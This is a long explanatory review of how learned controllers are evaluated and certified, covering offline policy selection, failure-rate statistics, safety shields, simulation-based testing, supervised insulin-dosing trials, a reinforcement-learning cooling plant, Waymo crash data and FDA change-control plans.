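TOReL, the companion method, applies the same idea to other offline algorithms. It trains an ensemble of models on the logged data, runs each candidate policy in the ensemble and selects the settings with the highest simulated return. Those algorithms don't train their policies to perform well across the ensemble, so Fellows and colleagues do not expect the simulated returns to be accurate in absolute terms. The selection only requires the returns to rank the candidates correctly.

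The researchers tested four algorithms on six logs and two of those algorithms on two more logs, for a total of 28 tuning tasks. On 18 tasks, simulated and true returns had a strong (above 0.5), statistically significant positive correlation. ReBRAC met this standard on seven of eight logs, but IQL met it on only two of eight. On the ten tasks that allowed a comparison with standard off-policy evaluation, TOReL met it on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and importance sampling on one.

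The online selection algorithm of Jackson and colleagues needed between 5,000 and 36,000 extra steps in the environment to match TOReL with ReBRAC on four logs, and did not match it on a fifth log within the budget. For an insulin pump, those extra steps would mean 10 to 75 days of trial doses.

On one Walker2d log, the correlation for the MOReL algorithm was −0.53 and statistically significant, so policies with higher predicted returns in the ensemble tended to do worse in the simulator. Calculating this correlation requires the true returns, so an operator with only the log could not have detected it. In the preprint's earlier set of tests, on the tasks without a strong positive correlation, TOReL's choices had an average regret of 0.433, only slightly lower than the 0.458 for settings picked at random.

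Even a perfect ranking does not show whether the top policy is good enough to deploy, because TOReL would still select a policy if every candidate caused severe hypoglycaemia.

### Warnings before deployment

Fellows and colleagues accept that SOReL's predictions can be unreliable, but say an operator can see the warning signs offline. In their tests with small Half-Cheetah logs, the simulated returns varied widely and the loss was poorly calibrated, so an operator would have known to wait. On Hopper, the loss was calibrated, but the returns still varied widely even with more data. They add that standard off-policy evaluation can be badly wrong without any comparable warning.

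This advantage is probably the best reason to use the method, but the researchers do not specify how narrow the spread must be before deployment. The calibration check also covers only logged situations. In other situations, the operator depends on the networks disagreeing, and they might not. If every network learned from small doses that glucose falls in proportion to insulin, they might all extend the same straight line to large doses, where the true response could be quite different.

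The preprint goes further and claims that the true regret is guaranteed to lie within the ensemble's range if the true environment lies in the space that the models span. An operator cannot check that condition. Even if it holds, the true regret may fall outside the range, because performance need not change smoothly between models. For example, a policy might control a robot arm well in two models, one where the arm naturally vibrates three times a second and one where it vibrates eight times a second. If the real arm naturally vibrates five times a second and the policy happens to push it at that rate, the arm could shake violently.

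The logs were also unusually favourable. SOReL's models used no prior knowledge of the environment, so Fellows and colleagues needed data from poor, average and expert behaviour. Random actions were enough for the two simple tasks. For the three robots, they collected "full-replay" data, which normally means all the data recorded while a learner improved from incompetent to skilled. They acknowledge that more specialised methods can outperform SOReL on standard benchmarks with less varied data.

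Simulated robots can fall over thousands of times to produce such a log. An equivalent log for an insulin pump would include long periods of bad dosing, subjecting patients to the trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid. A manufacturer's real records come mostly from one competent algorithm.

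## Tests of how often a controller fails

A controller whose average return matches the predicted value can still fail too often. Developers can partly limit its failure rate before it acts by restricting what it learns from and which actions it may take. To measure the failure rate that remains, they have to run the controller and count failures.

### Turning a failure rate into a cost budget

A constrained decision problem is the search for the best policy within a cost budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows how to express a limit on the probability of failure as a cost budget. The cost is 1 at the step when the system enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step, and the system can't recover once it has failed. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is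 the probability of failure.

Discounting loosens this limit, just as it weakens a penalty for failure. If γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.01 and the risk is the same at every step, the limit allows a risk of about one in 9,800 per step. For an insulin pump that makes 480 decisions a day, this is nearly a 5% chance of failure each day.

Wagener and colleagues' algorithm, SAILR, learns by acting under a shield. If the learner proposes an action that looks riskier than a backup policy's choice by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes over and the learner receives a penalty. They prove that the final policy, running without the shield, fails with a probability of at most the backup policy's plus ε. Here ε is how far the learner falls short of the best solution to the penalised problem. The regret is at most

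ε + 2P/(1 − γ),

where P is the probability that the shield would override the best policy during a run. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, the bound allows a regret of 20 plus ε if the shield would override the best policy in 10% of runs. An operator usually knows neither ε nor P, so the theorem describes the method and does not certify a particular controller.

### Certifying the training data

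Sometimes nobody can write down a trustworthy failure cost, but people can judge which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole run went over budget. Haroon and Fleming (2026) use these judgements in *Certified Safety Curation* to choose which logged runs a policy should imitate.

1. Train a network on the clip comparisons to score the safety of each state, and average the scores over each logged run.
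2. Draw 200 runs at random from the log and label each one as within budget or over it.
3. Take the 15% of runs with the highest scores and use the labels to test whether at most 25% of them are over budget. If the selection passes, test a larger one, and continue until one fails.
4. Train a policy to imitate the largest selection that passed.

If more than 25% of the runs in a selection are unsafe, the test has at most a 10% chance of certifying it. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will fall in the top 15%. If exactly a quarter of that selection were unsafe, four or fewer of the 30 would be unsafe about 10% of the time, and five or fewer about 20% of the time. The selection therefore passes only if four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe, an observed share of at most about 13%. A selection with a true unsafe share of 20% meets the requirement but would pass only about one time in four.

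If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate. It then trains the policy on a cautious selection, which it reports as uncertified.

The resulting policies kept their average failure cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks. The method issued certificates on only four of those 12. The failure costs came from the benchmark's own cost function.

The 10% limit applies to all attempts, including those that end in a refusal, so more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. A certificate deserves little trust on a task where the method nearly always refuses. When Haroon and Fleming repeatedly redrew the 200 labels for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued certificates in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. On another task, Half-Cheetah, it issued certificates in 24% of draws, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

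More importantly, the certificate covers the training data, not the policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, within the 25% limit, but the policies trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The method had not certified that selection. A certificate would have been correct, but it would not have shown an operator that the policies exceeded the budget. Policies that imitated only runs within budget also exceeded their budgets on three of 20 tasks. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to imitation errors and to training runs that were only just within budget.

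### What it took to certify the policy

Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to bound their own behaviour, so they trained five copies of the policy for each task and ran each copy 100 times. Across all the tasks, the upper limit on the probability of going over budget was 22.4% at 90% confidence, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole log. Most of the policies met their budgets on average, but many individual runs went over.

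Certifying the average cost took many more runs. The cost of a single run could reach 1,000, while the budgets were 20 or 25. With a range that wide, the empirical Bernstein inequality's allowance for rare, very large values is about 71 after 100 runs. That exceeds both budgets, so no policy could pass. With 2,000 runs the allowance falls to 3.5, so Haroon and Fleming did 2,000 new runs of each of the 75 policies, 150,000 in total. They certified the average cost for all five copies on ten of the 15 tasks.

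The extra runs also showed that the copies differed. On one navigation task, the five copies had an average cost of 21, within the budget of 25, but two of them exceeded it, averaging 59 and 28. Statistics about the training data were too weakly related to cost to identify such copies beforehand.

These runs take only computer time. On real patients with insulin pumps, 2,000 one-day runs would mean about five and a half patient-years under a policy that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

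### A shield learned from a log

Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from logged data in three steps.

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each probability. All the intervals together are correct with a probability of at least 90%.
2. For each action, find the highest probability of failure that these intervals allow, assuming that the controller makes the safest choices afterwards. Failure here means entering an unsafe state before reaching a target state, or never reaching one.
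3. Block the action if that probability reaches a threshold, θ.

The shield is combined with SPIBB, a safe policy improvement method that keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the log has too few records to justify a change. Ordinary SPIBB also keeps any dangerous baseline behaviour in those places. The shielded version removes blocked actions from the baseline first, so it doesn't require a safe baseline.

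Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four simulated benchmarks 1,000 times. In the largest, a Pacman-like maze with 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the average unshielded result at every log size. On an icy grid with holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal. Unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and sometimes fell into the holes.

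The intervals need a lot of data to be informative. The icy grid has 64 states and four actions, each with about three possible outcomes. With three records of an action in a state, the margin on each probability is larger than 1, so the interval rules out no values. A margin of 0.01 requires about 48,000 records of every action in every state. However, the shield also starts with a list of possible transitions, so it can identify some actions as harmless without any counts. When logs are small, this list probably provides much of the protection. For an insulin pump, it would mean knowing in advance which doses could never cause severe hypoglycaemia in a given state.

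The guarantee also applies to each action separately, without counting risks already taken. With θ just above 1%, the shield allows an action that has a 1% chance of immediate failure and is otherwise safe. A policy that took such an action at each of 100 steps would fail in 63% of runs without the shield ever blocking it. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, the software allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

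### No failures in n runs

The most direct way to bound the failure rate of a finished controller is to run it. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability would be below 5% for some value of p, a clean record rules out that value at 95% confidence. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

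For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a controller fails in at most 1% of runs, a tester needs 300 runs without a failure. Showing that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one device. A fleet of 100,000 insulin pumps would accumulate those hours in about 3.4 years, but the test would expose patients to the risk it is meant to measure.

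The same reasoning gives a limit when some runs do fail.

| Failures in 300 runs | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

A good controller can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

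The runs must also be independent. Suppose ten patients each use an insulin pump for 30 nights without a failure. If the pump's controller works every night for some patients and fails every night for others, those 300 nights provide only as much information as ten runs. The upper limit on the share of patients for whom it fails is then 26% rather than 1%. The tester must also keep the controller unchanged and draw the test conditions from those in which it will be used.

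### Comparing robot policies on hardware

Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller than this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically manage only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because someone has to reset the scene every time. Even a controller that completes 60 trials without a failure could still fail 5% of the time.

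Most of these tests compare the success rates of two policies. With so few trials, an evaluator may be tempted to keep checking the results and stop once the new policy is ahead. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of trials raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, lets an evaluator check the results repeatedly without increasing the error rate. The evaluator fixes the permitted rate of false positives and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, STEP either declares one policy better or continues to another pair. If the evidence is still too weak when the trials reach the maximum, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

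Even with that saving, small differences are hard to detect. A standard calculation for a test of fixed size gives about 300 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 45% and 55%, and about 3,700 for failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 60 trials, a laboratory can detect a large improvement in a robot that often fails, but it can't tell whether the failure rate of a reliable robot has halved.

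### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

A robot that avoids obstacles in every training room may have adapted to those rooms. A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on its expected loss in new rooms, without holding out any rooms for testing. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists use these bounds both to certify policies and as a training objective.

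The method in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) starts with a probability distribution over policies, P₀, chosen before training. Training on N environments produces a new distribution, P, and the robot draws its policy from P. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution, so the bound is higher for a policy that fits the training environments too closely. Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the robot trains in 1,000 rooms, KL(P‖P₀) = 10 and δ = 0.05. If the robot collides in 5% of training runs, the bound on its collision rate in new rooms is 14%. A tighter version of the inequality, which the paper uses for its final results, gives about 10%.

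With no collisions, the sharper version gives a limit of 1.7% on the collision rate. For a policy fixed in advance, 1,000 runs without a collision would give a limit of 0.3%. The PAC-Bayes limit is higher because the method uses the same rooms for training and certification, but this saves the tester from finding another 1,000 rooms.

The certificate applies to a policy drawn at random from P, so it limits the average failure rate over possible draws, not the failure rate of each one. It also assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. *PAC-Bayes Control* includes a version for changed conditions, but someone must specify how large the change could be. In the example, a change large enough to increase one type of room from 10% to 26% of all rooms would raise the limit on collisions from 10% to about 26%.

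### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may model friction, lighting or contact wrongly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by repeating a random sample of the simulated tests on the real robot. Their method, SureSim, estimates the real score as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired tests.

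If the simulated average is 0.80 and the robot scores 0.10 less than the simulator in the paired tests, the estimate is 0.70. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of tests, so the result is a certificate even though the simulator is imperfect.

Badithela and colleagues combined real and simulated tests of a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. A complete success scored 1, and a partial success scored less. They used 60 pairs of real and simulated tests, with each score averaged over five attempts with one object, and up to 700 additional simulated tests. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% confidence interval from the combined tests was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real tests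 alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware tests.

They also tested π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, from four starting positions. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and the saving was over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. More simulation can't fix this, because the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the differences between real and simulated scores vary.

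*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a related method that computes separate confidence intervals for the simulated average and the correction. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, this two-stage approach needed more simulations to reach the same precision. An interval 0.16 wide is useful for judging a robot's average skill but far too wide to certify a failure rate of 1%.

### Simulators learned from video

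Building a simulator by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use world models, which learn from recordings to predict what a robot's camera would see after each action. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the predicted and real success rates of six robot policies, each over the same 90 sessions. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos, and the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

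*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats this kind of correlation as the main measure of a world model's quality. The correlation is good for ranking policies but not for certifying them, because a model that predicted exactly half the true failure rate for every policy would still have a correlation of 1.

World models can also underestimate how often a controller fails. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated videos with those in a conventional simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. Existing models sometimes showed a successful grasp where the robot had missed. Based on a line fitted to their predictions, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's new model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still much larger than a tolerable failure rate for a dangerous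 machine.

A world model that estimates a policy's success rate correctly may still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on simulated and real robot tasks and found that models could agree with the reference results on success but still get wrong the type of failure or the conditions under which success turns into failure. An engineer who relied on such a model could fix the wrong fault.

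### Rare failures in simulation

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Suppose a sensor fault and a large meal coincide on one night in 10,000, and an insulin controller fails on 1% of those nights. These failures then occur on one night in a million, so an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million nights to produce 100 of them.

Rare-event simulation concentrates on the dangerous conditions and then corrects for how rarely they occur. An engineer could simulate 10,000 nights with both the fault and the meal, see about 100 failures, and multiply the failure rate by 1/10,000, the probability of such a night. This is importance weighting again, applied to the environment's behaviour instead of the controller's actions. It gives the same answer as direct simulation with one ten-thousandth of the runs, and its sampling error is about 10%.

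A related approach searches for the conditions where a policy begins to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies properties such as friction and mass, and runs more tests near the boundary between success and failure. These tests help engineers find weaknesses, but the share of tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use unless engineers weight the conditions by how often they occur there.

An imperfect simulator adds an error that more runs cannot remove. If the fault and meal actually coincide on one night in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. If the controller also fails on 5% of those nights instead of 1%, the estimate is 50 times too low. Badithela and colleagues point out this weakness in simulated tests of self-driving cars, which have used importance sampling to support statistical claims of safety. These guarantees can be biased because the real distribution of environments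 is difficult to model.

Paired real runs can limit this error, because

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which real and simulated outcomes disagree.

If the simulator and the real system agree in all 300 paired runs, the disagreement rate is at most about 1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit on the real failure rate is then just over 1%, even if the simulated failure rate is one in a million. Lowering the limit on the disagreement rate to one in a million would take 3 million paired runs without a disagreement, as many as would be needed to test the controller directly.

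Testers can do better by staging a known hazard in the real world. If the controller completes 300 real runs with the sensor fault and the large meal without failing, its failure rate under those conditions is at most about 1%. If those conditions occur on one night in 10,000, they cause at most about one failure in a million nights. This calculation requires knowing how often the hazard occurs, and it leaves out hazards nobody thought to stage. A car maker can stage many hazards on a closed track with dummies, but doctors can't deliberately provoke dangerous conditions in hundreds of patients.

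## Trials and supervised operation of learned controllers

Doctors can still test a learned dosing controller on patients if someone checks each dose before a nurse gives it. Learned controllers have dosed insulin in hospital wards this way, and others have run cooling plants and driven taxis with less direct supervision. None of the published results for these systems includes a regret bound. The teams compared their controllers with existing practice and relied on people or built-in limits to catch mistakes.

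### Insulin doses that a doctor had to confirm

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They developed it using the records of 12,981 patients. One part learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to a dose, and another learned to choose doses by practising on those predictions. Training also penalised doses that differed from the doctors' own, which discouraged the system from choosing treatments the records didn't cover.

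RL-DITR went through three checks before the trial. First, it scored higher than other learned methods on an importance-weighted estimate from the records. A panel of specialists then set reference doses for 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from these by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior doctors and 1.46 for junior ones. So it dosed much like an experienced doctor, although a small average difference does not rule out a rare large overdose. Finally, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside and used the ones they accepted.

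Sixteen patients took part in the trial in 2022, for up to five days each. Doctors reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last day, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l (about 200 to 155 mg/dl), and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but having no cases among 16 patients only rules out rates above about 17%. The trial also had no comparison group, and patients admitted with poorly controlled diabetes might have improved anyway on hospital meals and daily attention from specialists.

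*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar system, run partly at the same Shanghai hospital. The paper describes the system as machine learning and never mentions reinforcement learning, so the system may have learned its rule in another way. For five days, 75 patients received doses from the system and 74 from senior doctors. Doctors reviewed the system's recommendations on their morning rounds and accepted 752 of 760.

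Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the healthy glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the senior doctors. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The system was therefore non-inferior to the doctors under the preset margin of 6 points, but the trial doesn't show that it was better. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

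If time in range is the reward, the lower end of that interval gives a limit on regret relative to the doctors:

regret of the supervised system ≤ regret of the senior doctors + 2.7 points.

Safe policy improvement methods are designed to provide this kind of certificate, and the trial produced it without modeling the patient or reweighting old records. But nobody knows the doctors' regret. If the best possible treatment would keep these patients in range 95% of the time, the doctors' regret would be about 21 percentage points, and the system's could be as high as 24.

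### Intensive care and anaesthesia

Recent reviews of intensive care and anaesthesia describe reinforcement-learning controllers that researchers tested on past records or in simulators. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, which recommends ventilator settings. Its developers trained it on more than 26,000 cases and evaluated it on held-out records. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* includes only simulation studies of reinforcement-learning controllers for the anaesthetic propofol.

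Estimates of a policy's benefit from patient records can vary substantially between groups of patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents an insulin dosing policy that scored 1.29 reward units above the clinicians in internal testing and 0.39 above them in external validation. A hospital that relied on the internal figure would have expected more than three times the benefit found in external validation.

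Some automatic drug delivery systems that use human-written rules have gone further. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 52 adults in which expert-system software gave a painkiller automatically during burn surgery. Reports of "AI" dosing often mix such systems with learned ones. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers a range of computational approaches. A successful trial of one approach is therefore weak evidence for another.

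### Cooling plants that retrained every day

A mistake in a cooling plant usually wastes electricity or makes people uncomfortable, so engineers can let a controller act without approving each decision. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller called BCOOLER that ran the chillers at a university and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

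The team had little evidence beforehand, with no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from the plant's existing rule-based controller. That controller always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many of its settings never changed. As a result, models trained on these records often predicted energy use from the weather and load alone. The engineers therefore wrote tests based on physics, such as how predicted energy use should change when a chiller's target temperature moves by half a degree. These tests caught faulty models, but the engineers couldn't use them to predict how well BCOOLER would perform.

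BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the plant's later readings. To apply the second kind, an ensemble of neural networks predicted each reading, and BCOOLER discarded any choice for which

average prediction + α · (disagreement between networks) > limit,

where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose water must stay at or below 7°C and α = 1. A choice with a predicted peak of 6.5°C passes if the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°C, but fails if it is 0.6°C. BCOOLER then usually took the choice with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. Occasionally it tried one whose energy use was uncertain but might be low.

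The building's own system checked every command and could change it. When no choice looked safe, BCOOLER returned control to the rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. It kept plant readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

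The paper gives no confidence interval for these savings. The controllers alternated for three months, so each ran for about 45 days. If daily energy use still varied by 15% after the adjustments, the 95% interval around a 9% saving would run from roughly 3% to 15%. The real interval could be narrower or wider. The result also doesn't describe one fixed policy, because BCOOLER retrained every day and the engineers corrected its software during the test.

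The building managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks. This is a simpler standard than cumulative regret, which would be a natural measure for a controller that learns as it runs. It tolerates some early losses, which is reasonable when those losses are higher electricity bills. The 2026 survey counts the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

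### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Intersection crashes with another vehicle that caused a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). The total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas over the same period.

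Waymo also publishes how many fewer crashes its cars have had than the benchmark. Dividing each of these numbers by the corresponding percentage reduction gives the approximate benchmark crash count.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 50 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 372 | 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 862 | 155 |

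Three serious crashes is a small count, so the estimated reduction is uncertain. If the benchmark of 50 were exact, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 82% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement on human drivers. Fatal crashes are rarer, so the evidence about them alone is weaker.

The main uncertainty is the benchmark, because Waymo did the analysis and people don't report every minor crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. The other 25 happened while a person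 was supervising, so including them would have mixed results from two different systems.

The taxi data are the best operating record here for a system without a human supervisor at the controls. They cover the whole vehicle, including any hand-written rules and backup systems, so its performance can't be credited to a learned policy alone.

### What each stage of a release can show

Developers can introduce a learned controller in stages. It first runs alongside the existing controller without affecting the system, then recommends actions that a person must approve, and finally acts on its own within limits.

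A silent controller receives live data and computes actions that nobody carries out. This shows whether the software copes with late or missing readings, and how often it disagrees with current practice. The records are also useful for confidence bounds, because the developers fixed the policy before collecting them. But if the doctor gives 4 units of insulin and the silent controller would have given 6, the next glucose reading reflects the 4 units. A controller whose small overdoses would build up over an evening can therefore look harmless, because each of its decisions starts from the state left by the doctor's treatment.

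In the advice stage, some of the controller's own actions reach the patient, so the developers can observe their effects, though the outcomes depend on both the controller and the supervisor. Decisions must also be slow enough for a person to review. Doctors could confirm RL-DITR's doses twice a day, but no one can approve an insulin pump's dose every three minutes. A pump would have to go almost directly from silent running to limited autonomy.

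Limited autonomy might mean letting the pump depart from the old algorithm's dose by up to 20%, and only at night. The results then carry over to wider use if those limits stay in place. Widening the range to 50% would allow doses that nobody has observed the controller give, so the developers would need new tests.

### How much a supervisor can hide

A rough bound on what would happen without the supervisor follows from how often the supervisor intervened. Let q be the probability that a run includes at least one rejected recommendation, and R the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Runs with and without the supervisor are the same until the first rejection, so

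J(controller alone) ≥ J(controller with supervisor) − q·R.

In the randomised insulin trial, the eight rejections affected at most eight of 75 patients, so q was at most about 10.7% in that sample. Time in range can vary by 100 points, so the system alone could have done up to 10.7 points worse than it did under supervision. In that worst case, its estimated 2.7-point advantage over the doctors would become an 8.0-point disadvantage, which exceeds the 6-point margin even before allowing for sampling error.

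That extreme is very unlikely, because a single uncorrected dose would have to keep a patient outside the healthy range for their whole stay. The bound is more worrying for rare harms. If each rejected dose would have caused severe hypoglycaemia in a different patient, giving those doses would have raised the share of patients who suffered it from zero to about 11%. Ying and colleagues recorded how doctors departed from the recommendations, but a trial like theirs cannot show what the rejected doses would have done.

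Supervision probably played a larger part in the 16-patient trial. If each patient had ten recommendations and doctors had a 9.8% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others, about 64% of patients would have had at least one rejection. Wang and colleagues' results therefore reflect the combined decisions of the system and the doctors.

A high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Doctors may accept 99% of recommendations because the doses are good, or because they have stopped checking them closely. A developer could find out which by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong recommendation, and stopping it before it reaches the patient if the doctor accepts it.

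The bound assumes that the supervisor affects safety only by rejecting recommendations. In both insulin trials, specialists also selected the patients and set the initial insulin regimen, and staff measured glucose several times a day. A system used at home would lose much of that protection even if the trial doctors had never rejected a dose.

### Controllers that change after approval

A controller that goes on learning after its trial is no longer exactly the one that passed. American law allows a maker of medical devices to describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and have the regulator authorise them with the original device. Changes that follow the plan then need no new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which isn't legally binding. The agency recommends that a plan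 contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including how the modified device should perform;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, with ways to reduce the risks.

The FDA's previous edition, from December 2024, describes the protocol in more detail. The maker should state in advance how it will collect data, retrain the model, judge its performance and deliver updates. Before testing a change, the maker should also set the standard that the change must meet. The test data should be separate from the training and tuning data, and should generally come from different sites.

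The FDA allows learning during use in principle. Its 2024 edition of the guidance explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, also called continuous learning. In the current edition, the FDA asks makers to specify whether changes will be automatic or manual, whether they will apply to every device or only some, and how often they will happen (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA also asked for guardrails on the range of automatic updates in the December edition (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024).

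An insulin pump that adjusted itself to each patient overnight would therefore need a plan for automatic, local changes, with a test that every new version must pass. BCOOLER's daily retraining might fit such a plan. Its deliberate trials of uncertain settings would be harder to justify in a pump, because a plan covers changes that the maker can show to be safe, and these settings are tried partly because their results are still unknown.

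Many devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's maker must compare it with the version from before any changes under that plan, so small losses in performance across later versions can't lower the standard for the next manufacturer. None of the three parts of a plan requires a bound on regret. As with the original approval, the maker proposes a performance standard and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

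### Whether practice has made regret bounds dispensable

Those who think a regret bound is unnecessary can point out that all these controllers acted without one, with encouraging results. Fellows and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody can deploy agents without a reliable regret bound where lives are at stake, which is false as a description of practice. Comparing a controller with doctors or human drivers also shows whether patients and passengers would be safer with the present arrangement, which is the question they are most likely to ask.

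A defender of regret bounds can reply that other safeguards provided the assurance. Doctors could reject the insulin doses, and BCOOLER operated within limits, with building safety checks and a conventional controller to fall back on. On this view, the trials show that an uncertified controller can be acceptable under competent supervision, but they can't show that it would have been acceptable on its own.

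The reply is convincing for the insulin trials, where the results without a doctor are unknown. It is less convincing for the cooling plants, because their limits and fallback were permanent parts of the system, and the alternating days measured how that system performed. Building managers do not need to know how the policy would behave without those safeguards.

Waymo's cars are the hardest case for anyone who defends requiring regret guarantees before deployment, because they have driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. But that record didn't exist when the first car drove without one, so it can't have justified that decision. It can justify continuing, and perhaps expanding to similar streets. A company with a new driving system would need other evidence before its first driverless trip.

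The reply also weakens the original demand. If supervision and limits can provide enough assurance, a regret bound is one way to get it and cannot be a requirement for every deployment. The case for requiring a bound is stronger where nobody can intervene fast enough and no simple limit rules out the serious harms. None of the medical trials tested a controller under those conditions.
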